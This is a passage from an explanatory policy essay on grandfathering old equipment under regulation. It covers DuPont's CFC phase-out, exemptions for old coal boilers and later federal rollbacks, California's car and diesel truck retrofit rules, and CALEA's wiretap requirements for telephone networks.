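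In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also helped pay for research and warned of economic harm. A spokesman said CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

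Customers started giving up CFCs before the government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal government then banned most spray-can uses. American factories were left with too much capacity, and for more than a decade CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation. European producers faced no such ban and kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

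When the EPA proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them. The pressure then eased because new reports from the National Academy of Sciences predicted less ozone loss and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had found several, but each was too toxic or too expensive to compete while customers could still buy CFCs.

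In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. The company also expected strict American rules if it did nothing. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA and won a settlement that required a decision on CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* explains that American firms risked being the only ones barred from using CFCs.

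In September 1986 the Alliance, and then DuPont, endorsed international limits. Neither wanted the United States to act alone. Richard Barnett of the Alliance wrote in the New York Times that November that industry would resist "premature, unilateral action" (quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*).

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported it but still denied that the science justified immediate cuts. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the Northern Hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By 1991 it was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

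### Did DuPont follow the science or the money?

DuPont said it had followed the science. In a 1986 position statement, the company wrote that it had earlier opposed further rules because scientists expected any ozone loss to be gradual, which left time for research. An executive later told Congress that nobody discussed the 1988 decision's effect on the business during the week it was made.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also had a financial motive. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few companies could make the substitutes, so competition would be weaker. Customers would pay the higher price only if governments took CFCs off the market. Some observers also suspected that expiring patents influenced the company, but DuPont officials denied it.

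Sources also disagree about whether the substitutes or the regulation came first. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont patented a process for making the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1980, and argues that the company backed regulation because it had something to sell. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects this. He told Grist (2011) that any competent chemist in 1974 could have listed a couple of dozen plausible substitutes, but that the threat of regulation drove the research needed to develop them.

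Later data support Parson. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) found that the protocol increased both science and innovation on substitutes. In a 2021 version of the paper, patents on substitutes had risen by 400 percent and scientific articles by 500 percent, compared with a control group. DuPont's 1980 process patent does not contradict this, because HFC-134a still had no commercial production technology in 1986.

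The timing also suggests that profit alone was not enough to change DuPont's position. In 1980, CFCs were already a poor business and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet it fought regulation and stopped researching them. By 1986, the evidence of ozone loss and the threat of an American rule had changed. The prospect of selling substitutes made it much easier for DuPont to give in, and probably explains why it later wanted a faster phase-out.

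The protocol was also easier to accept because it limited the production of CFCs and did not require anyone to scrap a refrigerator. Owners of existing equipment still worried about supplies when DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, but recycled CFCs could meet much of the need. The coolant was such a small part of the cost of new equipment that even a large increase in its price made little difference.

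DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Instead of waiting for its substitute, many electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed the extra profits created by the scarcity of CFCs. DuPont had also hoped to meet up to 40 percent of CFC demand with HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer less, but Congress restricted those as well. Now the incumbent again, DuPont warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes.

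Chemours, the company's successor in this business, later promoted newer coolants called HFOs, in which it had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Its chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to discuss them. According to The Intercept (2018), Chemours wanted the agency's help to replace the older coolants and to keep out more environmentally friendly alternatives.

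## What happened when old power plants were exempted?

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set the first federal limits on sulfur dioxide from large American power plants. Coal-fired boilers produce most of this gas, which contributes to acid rain, asthma and bronchitis. The act limited large boilers to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from their coal, but the limit applied only to boilers that owners began building or modified after 1971. Congress left older boilers to the states, whose rules were generally more lenient.

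Utilities could meet this limit by buying low-sulfur coal. In 1977 Congress added a stricter program called New Source Review. Anyone building a large boiler needed a permit and had to remove up to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide that the coal would otherwise release, which usually meant installing a scrubber. Existing boilers were again exempt.

The exemption saved old plants a lot of money. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. Installation on a 650-megawatt boiler cost $65 million to $162 million, so the cost per megawatt was far higher for small boilers. A scrubber also raises fuel use by about 2 percent, and its corrosive chemicals can shorten a boiler's life. Permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496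 days between 2002 and 2014. In areas that failed federal air standards, builders generally also had to pay for emission cuts elsewhere.

Lawmakers expected old boilers to close after about 30 years of use, gradually phasing out the exemption. At a hearing on the 1977 changes, Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still in use in 2018.

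### When a repair becomes a modification

A boiler's exemption ended if its owner modified it in a way that increased pollution. Without this limit, a utility could have replaced an old boiler part by part and never installed a scrubber. But the EPA could not sensibly treat every new valve as a modification, so its rules excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement. They did not specify how large a job could be and still count as routine.

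Some utilities did major work on their exempt plants. In a court case that Bialek and colleagues describe, a Duke Energy representative admitted that by the late 1980s several of the company's exempt plants were in such bad condition that they were often or always out of service. A utility would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit. Inflation probably explains some of that difference.

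The EPA did little to enforce the trigger until the late 1990s. In 1999 the Justice Department began suing utilities over projects like these, and the companies replied that the work was routine. Duke, sued in 2000, also argued that a project counted as a modification only if it raised the boiler's hourly emissions. Under that test, an owner could repair a boiler that rarely worked, run it all year and keep the exemption, even though its annual emissions would rise greatly. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could count annual emissions instead.

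By then the government had started to relax the rules. According to Nash and Revesz, the Bush administration began to allow much more work on exempt plants in 2002. The next year, the EPA issued a rule that would have treated replacements costing up to 20 percent of a unit's value as routine, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2006. Van Doren and Taylor reported in *New Source Review* (2003) that the EPA's enforcement lawyers were giving up cases against old Midwestern plants. According to Hsu, the Justice Department was still pursuing other cases in 2006.

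The administration argued that owners would modernize their plants if they could do so without losing the exemption. Nash and Revesz accept that this was true of some projects. They object that the policy discouraged other worthwhile modernization, and that owners who can keep updating an old plant have even less reason to replace it.

The trigger did make owners more reluctant to invest. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that stricter enforcement reduced capital spending at vulnerable plants. An earlier version of the study reported no discernible effect on the plants' emissions or other inputs, although less investment might be expected to make plants less efficient and more polluting. The threat of a lawsuit may have made some plants cleaner. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) found that plants reduced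 their emissions when the EPA seemed likely to take action against them.

### Did the exemption keep old boilers running?

Boilers built between 1983 and 1992, most of which had to comply with New Source Review, were slightly less likely to be running in 2014 than boilers built in the previous decade. Normally, more of the newer ones would survive, so this suggests that the exemption kept older boilers running. The survival of so many old boilers is weaker evidence, because boilers may simply last longer than lawmakers thought.

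*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same team's study, tested the exemption's effect using data on coal boilers from 1985 to 2018, including hourly records of operation and emissions from 1995 onward. The team also searched state codes and old EPA documents to reconstruct the state sulfur rules that applied to each boiler.

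The study compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review, adjusting for differences such as age, size and state rules. Exempt boilers tend to be older, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. This was easier because New Source Review applied to different kinds of boilers at different times, so boilers of similar age could face different rules. It applied first to large utility boilers, then to medium-sized commercial and industrial boilers in 1984 and to smaller ones in 1989.

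The exemption reduced a boiler's probability of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those rates held for 30 years, about 62 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 29 of every 100 without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days of continuous operation. Both effects are strong evidence of new source bias.

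The extra sulfur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, according to what the researchers call a conservative estimate. This estimate excludes other pollutants, such as carbon dioxide, and is less certain than the other figures. The estimate in their 2022 working paper was many times higher.

In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) asked how much cleaner the air would have been under different rules. In Heutel's model, each boiler's owner decides every year whether to keep it or replace it with one that burns coal or another fuel. The owner of a coal boiler can also add a scrubber or buy low-sulfur coal. An owner who replaces an exempt boiler loses the exemption. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start of that period, 87 percent of them were exempt from the 1970 standards.

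In the simulation, ending the exemption in 1985 reduced sulfur dioxide emissions in 1995 by 60 percent. The effect was so large mainly because most boilers were exempt. It might have been larger, because the model omits new pollution controls that a stricter policy might have encouraged people to invent.

When Heutel weakened the standards for new boilers in the simulation, utilities built more boilers and emissions rose. The strict standards had discouraged investment in new boilers, and in particular in coal boilers, which were dirtier than new boilers that burned oil or gas. Strict standards for new plants therefore led to less total pollution than weak ones, not more, as some critics had feared. Standards that also covered old plants would have reduced pollution far more.

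Other studies have found mixed results. An early version of Bushnell and Wolfram's *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found suggestive evidence that plants stayed open longer where environmental rules were strictest, but no effect on their operating costs or fuel efficiency. Coysh and colleagues (2020) compared countries and found that power plants retired later where the rules for old and new plants differed more. But Levinson (1999) found no significant effect of exemptions on the age of American printing and paint factories. Exemptions may prolong the life of old plants most when the equipment required of new ones is expensive, as scrubbers are.

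### Free allowances for old plants

In 1990 Congress brought the exempt plants under a federal program that capped total sulfur dioxide emissions but did not require any of them to install a scrubber. Owners needed a tradable allowance for every ton they emitted, whatever the age of the boiler. The program started in 1995 with the largest boilers and later covered all those above 25 megawatts.

The government gave existing plants free allowances. To work out each plant's share, it multiplied the heat from the fuel the plant had burned in 1985–1987 by an emissions rate, then adjusted the result to fit the cap. For example, if a plant's coal produced 10 trillion Btu of heat a year and the rate was 1.2 pounds per million Btu, the owner would receive 6,000 allowances a year before any adjustment. If the plant emitted 15,000 tons, the owner would have to buy another 9,000. If a scrubber reduced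 emissions to 1,500 tons, the owner would have 4,500 to sell.

Free allowances reduced the cost to incumbents, as the earlier exemption had, but they did not reward owners for keeping old boilers. Owners lost the exemption if they replaced an exempt boiler, but they kept receiving a plant's allowances even after closing it. Bialek and colleagues therefore think the free allowances probably did not affect how long boilers stayed open or how much they ran. Owners still had a reason to reduce pollution, because each ton they avoided left them with one more allowance to sell or one fewer to buy.

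Coal plants emitted about 16 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990. By 2004, emissions from power plants had fallen by about a third, even though the country generated more electricity from coal. Many owners of exempt boilers had found it profitable to install scrubbers or switch to low-sulfur coal. The program caused only part of the drop, because railway deregulation had also made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from the West. But the program's cuts cost far less than the highest industry forecasts.

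Old boilers still had an advantage under the program, because new boilers had to comply with both the program and New Source Review. The incentive to cut emissions weakened after a successor program began in 2015, because its limits were so lenient that allowances sold for between $1 and $5.

### Federal rules for old coal plants since 2025

The EPA also wrote rules that applied directly to existing coal plants. In 2012 it limited their emissions of mercury, arsenic and other toxic pollutants. In 2024 it tightened some of those limits and introduced carbon standards for existing plants. The Trump administration has since undone most of the 2024 changes.

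In April 2025, President Trump exempted a list of plants from the tighter toxic-pollution limits for two years ending in July 2029. He added six more plants in July 2025. In February 2026, the EPA repealed the main changes to the standards for every plant, but left the 2012 limits in place (*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 2026).

| Requirement | 2012 rule, still in force | 2024 rule, repealed in 2026 |
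|---|---|---|
| Particles from existing coal plants | 0.030 pounds per million Btu | 0.010 pounds per million Btu |
| Mercury from existing plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal | 4.0 pounds per trillion Btu | 1.2 pounds per trillion Btu |
| How plants monitor particles | Quarterly tests or continuous monitoring | Continuous measurement of emissions only |

The law requires the EPA to update these limits when "necessary" in light of new technology. The agency now argues that the tighter particle limit was too expensive and that the 2012 rule had left little risk to health. It also argues that some plants could not meet the mercury limit because boilers and lignite vary so much. It expects the repeal to save between $69 million and $78 million a year.

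Critics told the EPA that it was misreading the law and had not shown that the 2024 limits were unnecessary (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026). Health and environmental groups have since asked a federal court to review the agency's decision (Earthjustice, *Petition for Review*). If they win and the 2024 limits return, Trump's exemptions could matter again.

In September 2026 the EPA also repealed most of the 2024 carbon standards, including those for existing coal plants. The EPA (2026) said that the standards relied on technology that was not available at the necessary scale and pace, and that they would have forced many plants to retire early. Lutz and Lawrence (2026) reported in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported repealing the standards that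 were based on carbon capture.

One of the repealed standards applied to existing coal plants that underwent a large modification. The EPA has also proposed repealing the remaining carbon standards, including those for modified plants. If it does, owners will be able to rebuild an old coal plant to any extent without triggering a federal carbon limit.

The government has also ordered some old plants to stay open against their owners' plans. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, which opened eight years before the Clean Air Act of 1970, was due to retire in May 2025. That month the Department of Energy used emergency powers to keep it running for 90 days, and it has kept renewing the order. Earlier administrations used these powers only occasionally, mainly for storms and other large disruptions, according to Inside Climate News. The department has issued similar orders for coal plants in Indiana,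 Colorado, Florida and Washington state, and for an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania.

A federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority because there was no real emergency at Michigan's Campbell coal plant. Judge Cornelia Pillard described the emergency power as a "narrow, last-resort backstop" (PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026)). The department asked the full court to rehear the case and, on November 13, issued a seventh order for Campbell despite the ruling (Daly's *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026)).

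On November 30, the Department of Energy ordered a coal unit in Orlando to remain available until the end of February 2027. The unit had been due to enter an extended shutdown in June 2026. The department's announcement, *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026), also credits Trump with saving more than 17 gigawatts of coal power from going offline in 2025. But according to Utility Dive, the emergency orders had covered only six plants totaling about 4.3 gigawatts, so owners presumably postponed most of those retirements without an order.

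The department says its orders prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives during the winter storms of early 2026, when Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has ever been needed to avoid a grid emergency. The plant's output during the storms does not show that it was needed, because other plants might have been able to replace that output.

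Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping its Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Opponents of the Department of Energy's orders expect households and businesses across the Midwest to pay that cost.

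## Why did California's car retrofits fail and its truck rule succeed?

While Congress exempted old power plants, California three times ordered owners of old vehicles to clean them up. The first attempt, which required crankcase devices on used cars in 1965, collapsed within months. The second, in the 1970s, lasted longer but applied to a shrinking number of aging cars. The third was a 2008 rule for diesel trucks and buses, and by 2022, 99 percent of the trucks registered in California complied with it.

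### Crankcase devices for used cars

A car without emission controls pollutes from its engine's crankcase as well as its exhaust pipe. Some of the fuel mixture leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, and older cars released it through a tube into the air. A valve and a hose can send it back into the engine to burn. General Motors engineers estimated that the crankcase produced 40 percent of a car's hydrocarbons, a main ingredient of smog, though other researchers thought the share might be as low as 10 percent. American carmakers agreed to fit the devices to all new California cars by 1961, at about $10 each, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emissions law.

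That left millions of older cars. From January 1964, most cars built between 1950 and 1960 needed a device before they could change owners. A 1963 law, reprinted in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), extended the requirement to owners who were keeping their cars. The deadline depended on the last digit of the license number, with 1 due in January 1965, 2 in February, and so on through October. After December 1965, the state would refuse to register a car without a device. This schedule spread out the work for garages but took no account of a car's age, value or condition.

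Drivers had trouble with the devices before the schedule began. In August 1964, a legislative committee held a hearing on whether to license mechanics, and its chairman said drivers had complained of damaged engines and exorbitant bills. Lester Jennings, a witness working with a group called Citizens for Smog Suppression, said the executive officer of the state's smog-device board had acknowledged more than 20,000 complaints about some 4 million devices. That is only about one complaint for every 200 devices, but Jennings doubted that most owners with engine trouble had complained. The board usually blamed mechanics for the problems.

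The committee reported in 1965 that the devices caused problems in used cars that had not appeared in new cars designed to have them. It suggested exempting cars that a device would harm, or that were worth too little to justify the installation charge. Failing that, it said, the state should require devices only on new cars. Although the backlash was real, these extracts probably show retrofitting at its worst, because carmakers' lawyers selected them while defending a lawsuit by several states.

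Much of the opposition to the car retrofits was about paperwork. In December 1964, the Department of Motor Vehicles mailed out registration renewals with a confusing pink insert that asked owners to swear, under penalty of perjury, that their cars complied. After thousands of complaints, the department dropped the affidavit and its director told car owners they could "simply forget the notices," according to Automotive Fleet's *California Eases Smog Rule* (1965). Nobody had to organize the drivers, because the state had sent them all the same annoying form at the same time. By Mancur Olson's reasoning, millions of people with a few dollars each at stake should have stayed quiet.

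The legislature then passed an urgency law so that owners who missed the deadline would not be committing a crime. According to the law's text, legislators were already planning to drop most of the requirement. Without the urgency law, owners would have had to risk prosecution or pay for a device they might not need. Once that risk was gone, they had no reason to install a device before the legislature decided.

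A second law in 1965 kept the requirement for cars from the 1963 model year onward, most of which already had devices. Cars from 1955 to 1962 needed one only when they were sold to somebody living in an air pollution control district, and older cars were exempt. California had dropped its deadline, so anyone who kept an old car could ignore the rule. The law also capped the price of a retrofit at $65.

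### Exhaust devices in the 1970s

From the start, the next two programs required retrofits when a car was sold. One covered cars from 1955 to 1965, which had no exhaust controls. The other covered cars from 1966 to 1970, whose factory controls reduced hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides, the other main ingredient of smog. A state official told a US Senate subcommittee in 1967 that those controls had increased nitrogen oxides by about 10 percent, so the state was now asking owners to fix a side effect of its own earlier standard.

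Most of the new devices changed the timing of the spark that ignites the fuel. This lowered the peak temperature in the engine, so less nitrogen oxide formed, but it could also reduce gas mileage by up to 10 percent. The Kar-Kit, one of the cheapest devices at around $10, came with a warning against sustained driving above 60 miles per hour. The law capped the installed price at $85 for the older cars and $35 for the newer ones.

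The program for the older cars began in the Los Angeles area in September 1972, and the program for the newer ones followed in April 1973. Austin and colleagues, in *Vehicle Emission Control*, gave the average reductions:

| Model years | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 42% | 14% | 10% |
| 1966–1970 | 2% | 8% | 24% |

The devices for older cars noticeably reduced hydrocarbon emissions. Those for newer cars fell short of the state's promise, made in a fact sheet, that every approved device would cut nitrogen oxides by at least 42 percent. In April 1973, state staff recommended rejecting two devices that had met the nitrogen-oxide standard, because they doubted that the small companies behind them could train mechanics and service a statewide program.

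In October 1980 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which had taken over the state's smog programs, decided to end the program for the older cars. CARB's *Resolution 80-55* (1980) gives several reasons. Few of the cars still lacked a device, and their owners often had low incomes. Rising gasoline prices had made the loss of mileage more expensive. The devices were running out, and nobody was restocking them. Some witnesses urged the board to keep any program that reduced pollution, however slightly, but the board accepted a small increase in emissions. New installations stopped in January 1981, although cars that already had a device were supposed to keep it. The program for the newer cars was still in force in December 1983, according to CARB's *Resolution 83-45* (1983).

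These programs did not collapse as the first one had, but they started too late to achieve much. The older cars were 7 to 17 years old in 1972, and the requirement applied only when they next changed hands, so many must have been scrapped first. The rest had few years left for a device to do any good, and their buyers were often the people least able to afford one.

### A timetable for diesel trucks

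CARB adopted the Truck and Bus Regulation in 2008. It applied to diesel vehicles weighing more than 14,000 pounds, including out-of-state trucks that operated in California. Many owners first had to install a soot filter and, years later, needed an engine that met the 2010 emissions standard, which usually meant buying a newer truck. Most engines built since 2010 also use selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia to break down nitrogen oxides.

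The deadlines depended on the age of the engine. CARB's *Enforcement Data* gives this schedule for trucks over 26,000 pounds:

| Engine model year | Soot filter required from | 2010-standard engine required from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | No filter step | January 2015 |
| 1994–1995 | No filter step | January 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | January 2012 | January 2020 |
| 2000–2004 | January 2013 | January 2021 |
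| 2005–2006 | January 2014 | January 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | Already fitted at the factory | January 2023 |

The schedule spared owners of the oldest trucks from buying a filter for a vehicle they would soon have to replace. Other owners who had to add a filter could use it for eight years before they had to replace the engine. Owners of lighter trucks didn't have to add filters, but they had to replace their trucks between 2015 and 2023. The schedule was a form of prospective grandfathering, since the owner of a truck with a 2009 engine had more than a decade to plan for its replacement.

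CARB had already loosened the rule to arrive at this schedule. The recession had cut trucking activity, so the board delayed the first deadlines by a year and most engine replacements by at least two. It also dropped the filter requirement for lighter trucks. Nobody challenged those changes in court, according to the California Court of Appeal's *John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, Inc. v. State Air Resources Board* (2018).

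By October 2013, about 20,000 of the 260,000 California trucks covered by the rule still needed a filter. Nearly 15,000 of them belonged to fleets of three trucks or fewer, whose owners had the most trouble borrowing money. The state offered grants and loans, and it gave owners another six months if they had applied for funding or had ordered a filter or a newer truck.

In 2014 the board adopted longer extensions. Its staff had proposed an extra year for the second truck in a small fleet and two extra years for the third, and the board later added more time for the second. It also gave more time to trucks that worked only in rural areas with cleaner air, and exempted more low-mileage trucks.

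Some of the changes helped owners who had already complied. They could use their filters longer before replacing the engine, and could keep operating if the manufacturer recalled their filter. The recall provision addressed a problem California's car owners had faced in 1964, when they obeyed the law and then had to deal with a faulty device.

### The fleets that had already paid

John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, a trucking company in Fresno, had gone into debt to comply with the original rule. In 2014, the company and the California Trucking Association sued CARB to overturn the extensions. They won in 2016, and again on appeal in January 2018.

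The court of appeal objected to how CARB had given small fleets more time, but did not rule out extensions altogether. In November 2013, before finishing its environmental review, the board had told owners that they could start relying on the planned changes. The court also found that CARB had studied the environmental effects too little, given evidence that the extensions would increase pollution compared with the existing rule. The plaintiffs put the increase at 21 tons of nitrogen oxides a day in 2017. CARB replied that emissions would still be falling, and that the result would be the same by 2023.

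The court's third objection was about competition. Fleets that had complied told CARB that rivals without compliance costs were undercutting their prices, and that further delay could bankrupt some of them. CARB argued that it had to consider only how California's trucking industry competed with companies from other states. The court ruled that if CARB "placed the state's thumb on the scale" for one group of California businesses, it also had to consider the effect on the others.

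CARB had defended the extensions as help for "the little guys" in *California Court decision on diesel rule hits small fleets and farmers hard*, its response to the 2016 ruling. Martinez (2018) reported in *CARB Loses Appeal in Lawsuit over Emissions Compliance* that a spokesman for the Western States Trucking Association, which represents many small fleets, accused the winners of using CARB's rules "to shaft smaller carriers." The head of the California Trucking Association said companies had spent millions on compliance "only to have the rules of the game changed midway through."

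The small fleets benefited somewhat from the extensions, which remained in use during the appeal. But after the 2018 decision, CARB had to tell owners still relying on the extensions that the ruling would affect them, as CARB's *Truck & Bus Lawson Lawsuit* explains.

In 1965, nobody had defended the car retrofit requirement as Lawson defended the truck rule. A driver who had bought a crankcase device might have resented a neighbor who hadn't, but did not lose business to that neighbor. Trucking companies compete on price, so those that had met the first filter deadlines in effect became a lobby for the later ones.

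### Blocking registrations

Even so, many owners ignored the rule. CARB's *Senate Bill 1 Report* (2025) shows that only 66 percent of California's trucks complied in 2016. The following year, the legislature passed a law that raised billions of dollars for roads and also required the DMV, from January 2020, to refuse registration to any diesel truck over 14,000 pounds that did not comply and was not exempt.

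| Year | California trucks in compliance | Out-of-state trucks in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 66% | 70% |
| 2017 | 80% | 75% |
| 2018 | 80% | 80% |
| 2019 | 83% | 86% |
| 2020 | 97% | 88% |
| 2021 | 98% | 93% |
| 2022 | 99% | 91% |

The rule also applied to out-of-state trucks, but the DMV did not register them and so could not block their registration. Between 2019 and 2020, compliance rose by 14 percentage points among California trucks and by only two among out-of-state trucks, which suggests that the block had a large effect. It may also have helped indirectly with out-of-state trucks, since CARB could concentrate its inspections on them.

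The rise from 66 to 83 percent came before the block took effect. CARB attributes it to new databases and more outreach and enforcement, though some owners were probably also preparing for 2020.

The registration figures could exaggerate the improvement, because a truck that loses its registration drops out of the data but its owner might keep driving it illegally. To check, CARB used roadside cameras that read license plates, mostly in Southern California. In 2022 it also found 99 percent compliance among the California trucks the cameras recorded. Compliance among out-of-state trucks was 95 percent, higher than in the registration data, which include trucks that may never enter California.

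California had threatened to withhold registration once before, in its 1963 law on crankcase devices. Registration checks are cheap to run because owners must register every year. But in 1965 the state had asked millions of drivers to understand a complicated rule and swear that they had followed it. In 2020 it could check about 400,000 trucks against its own records. The owners were mostly businesses that had known about the rule for more than a decade, and most had already complied. By then the block applied only to a minority with few allies, whereas in 1965 it would have applied to almost anyone with an old car.

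### Cleaner trucks at the Caldecott Tunnel

Compliance figures do not measure changes in air quality. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measured exhaust from trucks entering the Caldecott Tunnel, on a highway near Oakland, in seven different years between 2010 and 2023. They parked a van of instruments on an overpass and drew in exhaust through a duct as each truck drove beneath. They calculated how much of each pollutant the truck emitted per kilogram of fuel by comparing the amount of that pollutant with the amount of carbon dioxide in the exhaust. They used the truck's license plate to look up its engine's age and emission controls.

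*Plume Capture Measurement of Vehicle Emissions at the Caldecott Tunnel* (Preble, Harley and Kirchstetter, 2024) found that average emissions of black carbon, the main component of diesel soot, fell by 92 percent from 2010 to 2023, and nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 75 percent. The share of trucks with soot filters rose from 15 percent to more than 99 percent.

Few of those filters were retrofits, however:

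| Year | No filter | Retrofitted filter | Factory filter, 2007–2009 engine | 2010 or newer engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (modeled) | 85% | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| 2014 | 28% | 8% | 31% | 33% |
| 2015 | 20% | 13% | 20% | 46% |
| 2018 | 9% | 12% | 20% | 59% |
| 2021 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 87% |
| 2023 | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

In the years sampled, retrofitted filters never appeared on more than about 13 percent of trucks. Most owners complied by buying a newer truck with controls designed for it. That avoided the main technical problem of the 1960s, when mechanics had to attach devices to engines not designed for them. The truck rule is therefore better evidence for forced replacement than for retrofitting.

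Some of the improvement would have happened without the rule, because trucks wear out and federal standards already required new engines to be much cleaner. The rule did remove the oldest trucks, and it seems to have brought forward many replacements, since the median engine age at the tunnel fell from eight years in 2010 to six by 2014. By 2023 the median was eight again, so the rule did not leave California with an unusually young fleet. With data from one tunnel and no similar site outside California for comparison, it is hard to say how much cleaner the rule made the trucks.

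The trucks also fell short of the standard the rule was meant to enforce. In 2023, their average nitrogen-oxide emissions were about seven times the limit for new engines. The trucks at the tunnel were climbing a hill, which makes engines produce more nitrogen oxides, but the heat from the climb should also have helped their catalytic systems work. Emissions also rose as the trucks aged. Among trucks with 2010 or newer engines, average black carbon emissions were 1.7 times as high in 2021–2023 as in 2014–2018.

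The truck rule was based on the engine's model year, so a truck with a 2012 engine complied even if its filter had worn out. In 2023 California began a separate program of regular inspections to find heavy trucks whose emissions controls have stopped working.

### What truck owners got in return

The 2017 law also gave owners something they wanted, a guaranteed useful life for their vehicles. CARB can no longer adopt a rule that makes anyone retire, replace or retrofit a commercial vehicle until its engine is 13 years old. If the vehicle has not covered 800,000 miles by then, the protection lasts until it has or until the engine is 18, whichever comes first. The guarantee did not weaken the existing truck rule. In effect, the law let the state enforce that rule much more strictly in exchange for leaving newer trucks out of future rules.

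CARB estimates that between 2024 and 2045 the guarantee will add about 82,000 tons of nitrogen oxides to the air and cause 1,288 premature deaths. It values the harm to health at $16.5 billion. These figures compare the guarantee with a hypothetical rule that would force most trucks off the road at 13 to 17 years old and replace many of them with zero-emission models. CARB might not have been able to pass or enforce such a rule. The estimate also leaves out the pollution prevented by the registration block, which was the other half of the bargain.

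The guarantee made new purchases more important to regulators. A company that bought a diesel truck in 2024 could expect to run it until at least 2037, and perhaps until 2042, whatever CARB learned in the meantime. CARB therefore tried to prevent some of those purchases through its Advanced Clean Fleets rule, adopted in 2023. The rule required trucks newly registered from 2024 to serve California's ports and rail yards to be zero-emission vehicles. Large private fleets faced a similar limit on purchases unless they agreed to meet targets for zero-emission trucks and give up the guarantee. But California needed federal permission for parts of the rule, and it withdrew its request in January 2025. CARB's staff then proposed repealing the requirements for port trucks and large private fleets.

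## How were telephone networks retrofitted, and why is encryption different?

Police once tapped a phone by attaching a wire to its line, but digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding made that less reliable. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA, which required carriers to build wiretapping capability into their networks. Congress promised $500 million toward the changes, a more generous offer than the grants and loans California offered truck owners.

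A carrier had to be able to isolate and intercept a suspect's communications and deliver them to police who had legal authority. It also had to supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers the suspect dialed, and protect the privacy of everyone else's calls. Police could not dictate the equipment's design, and a carrier that followed a published industry standard counted as compliant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, summarizes these duties in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

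### Who paid for the switches?

CALEA let the Attorney General pay all reasonable costs of modifying equipment installed by January 1, 1995. If the government did not agree to pay, no court could order the change until the carrier replaced the equipment, significantly upgraded it or otherwise made major modifications to it.

Carriers generally had to pay for anything newer, but they could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not "reasonably achievable." In deciding, the FCC weighed matters such as cost, telephone rates and public safety. If it agreed with the carrier and the Attorney General declined to pay the extra cost, the carrier counted as compliant under the US Code.

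| Equipment | Who pays for the change | If the government does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Installed by January 1, 1995 | Government | Exempt until replacement or major modification |
| Installed later, compliance reasonably achievable | Carrier | Carrier must comply anyway |
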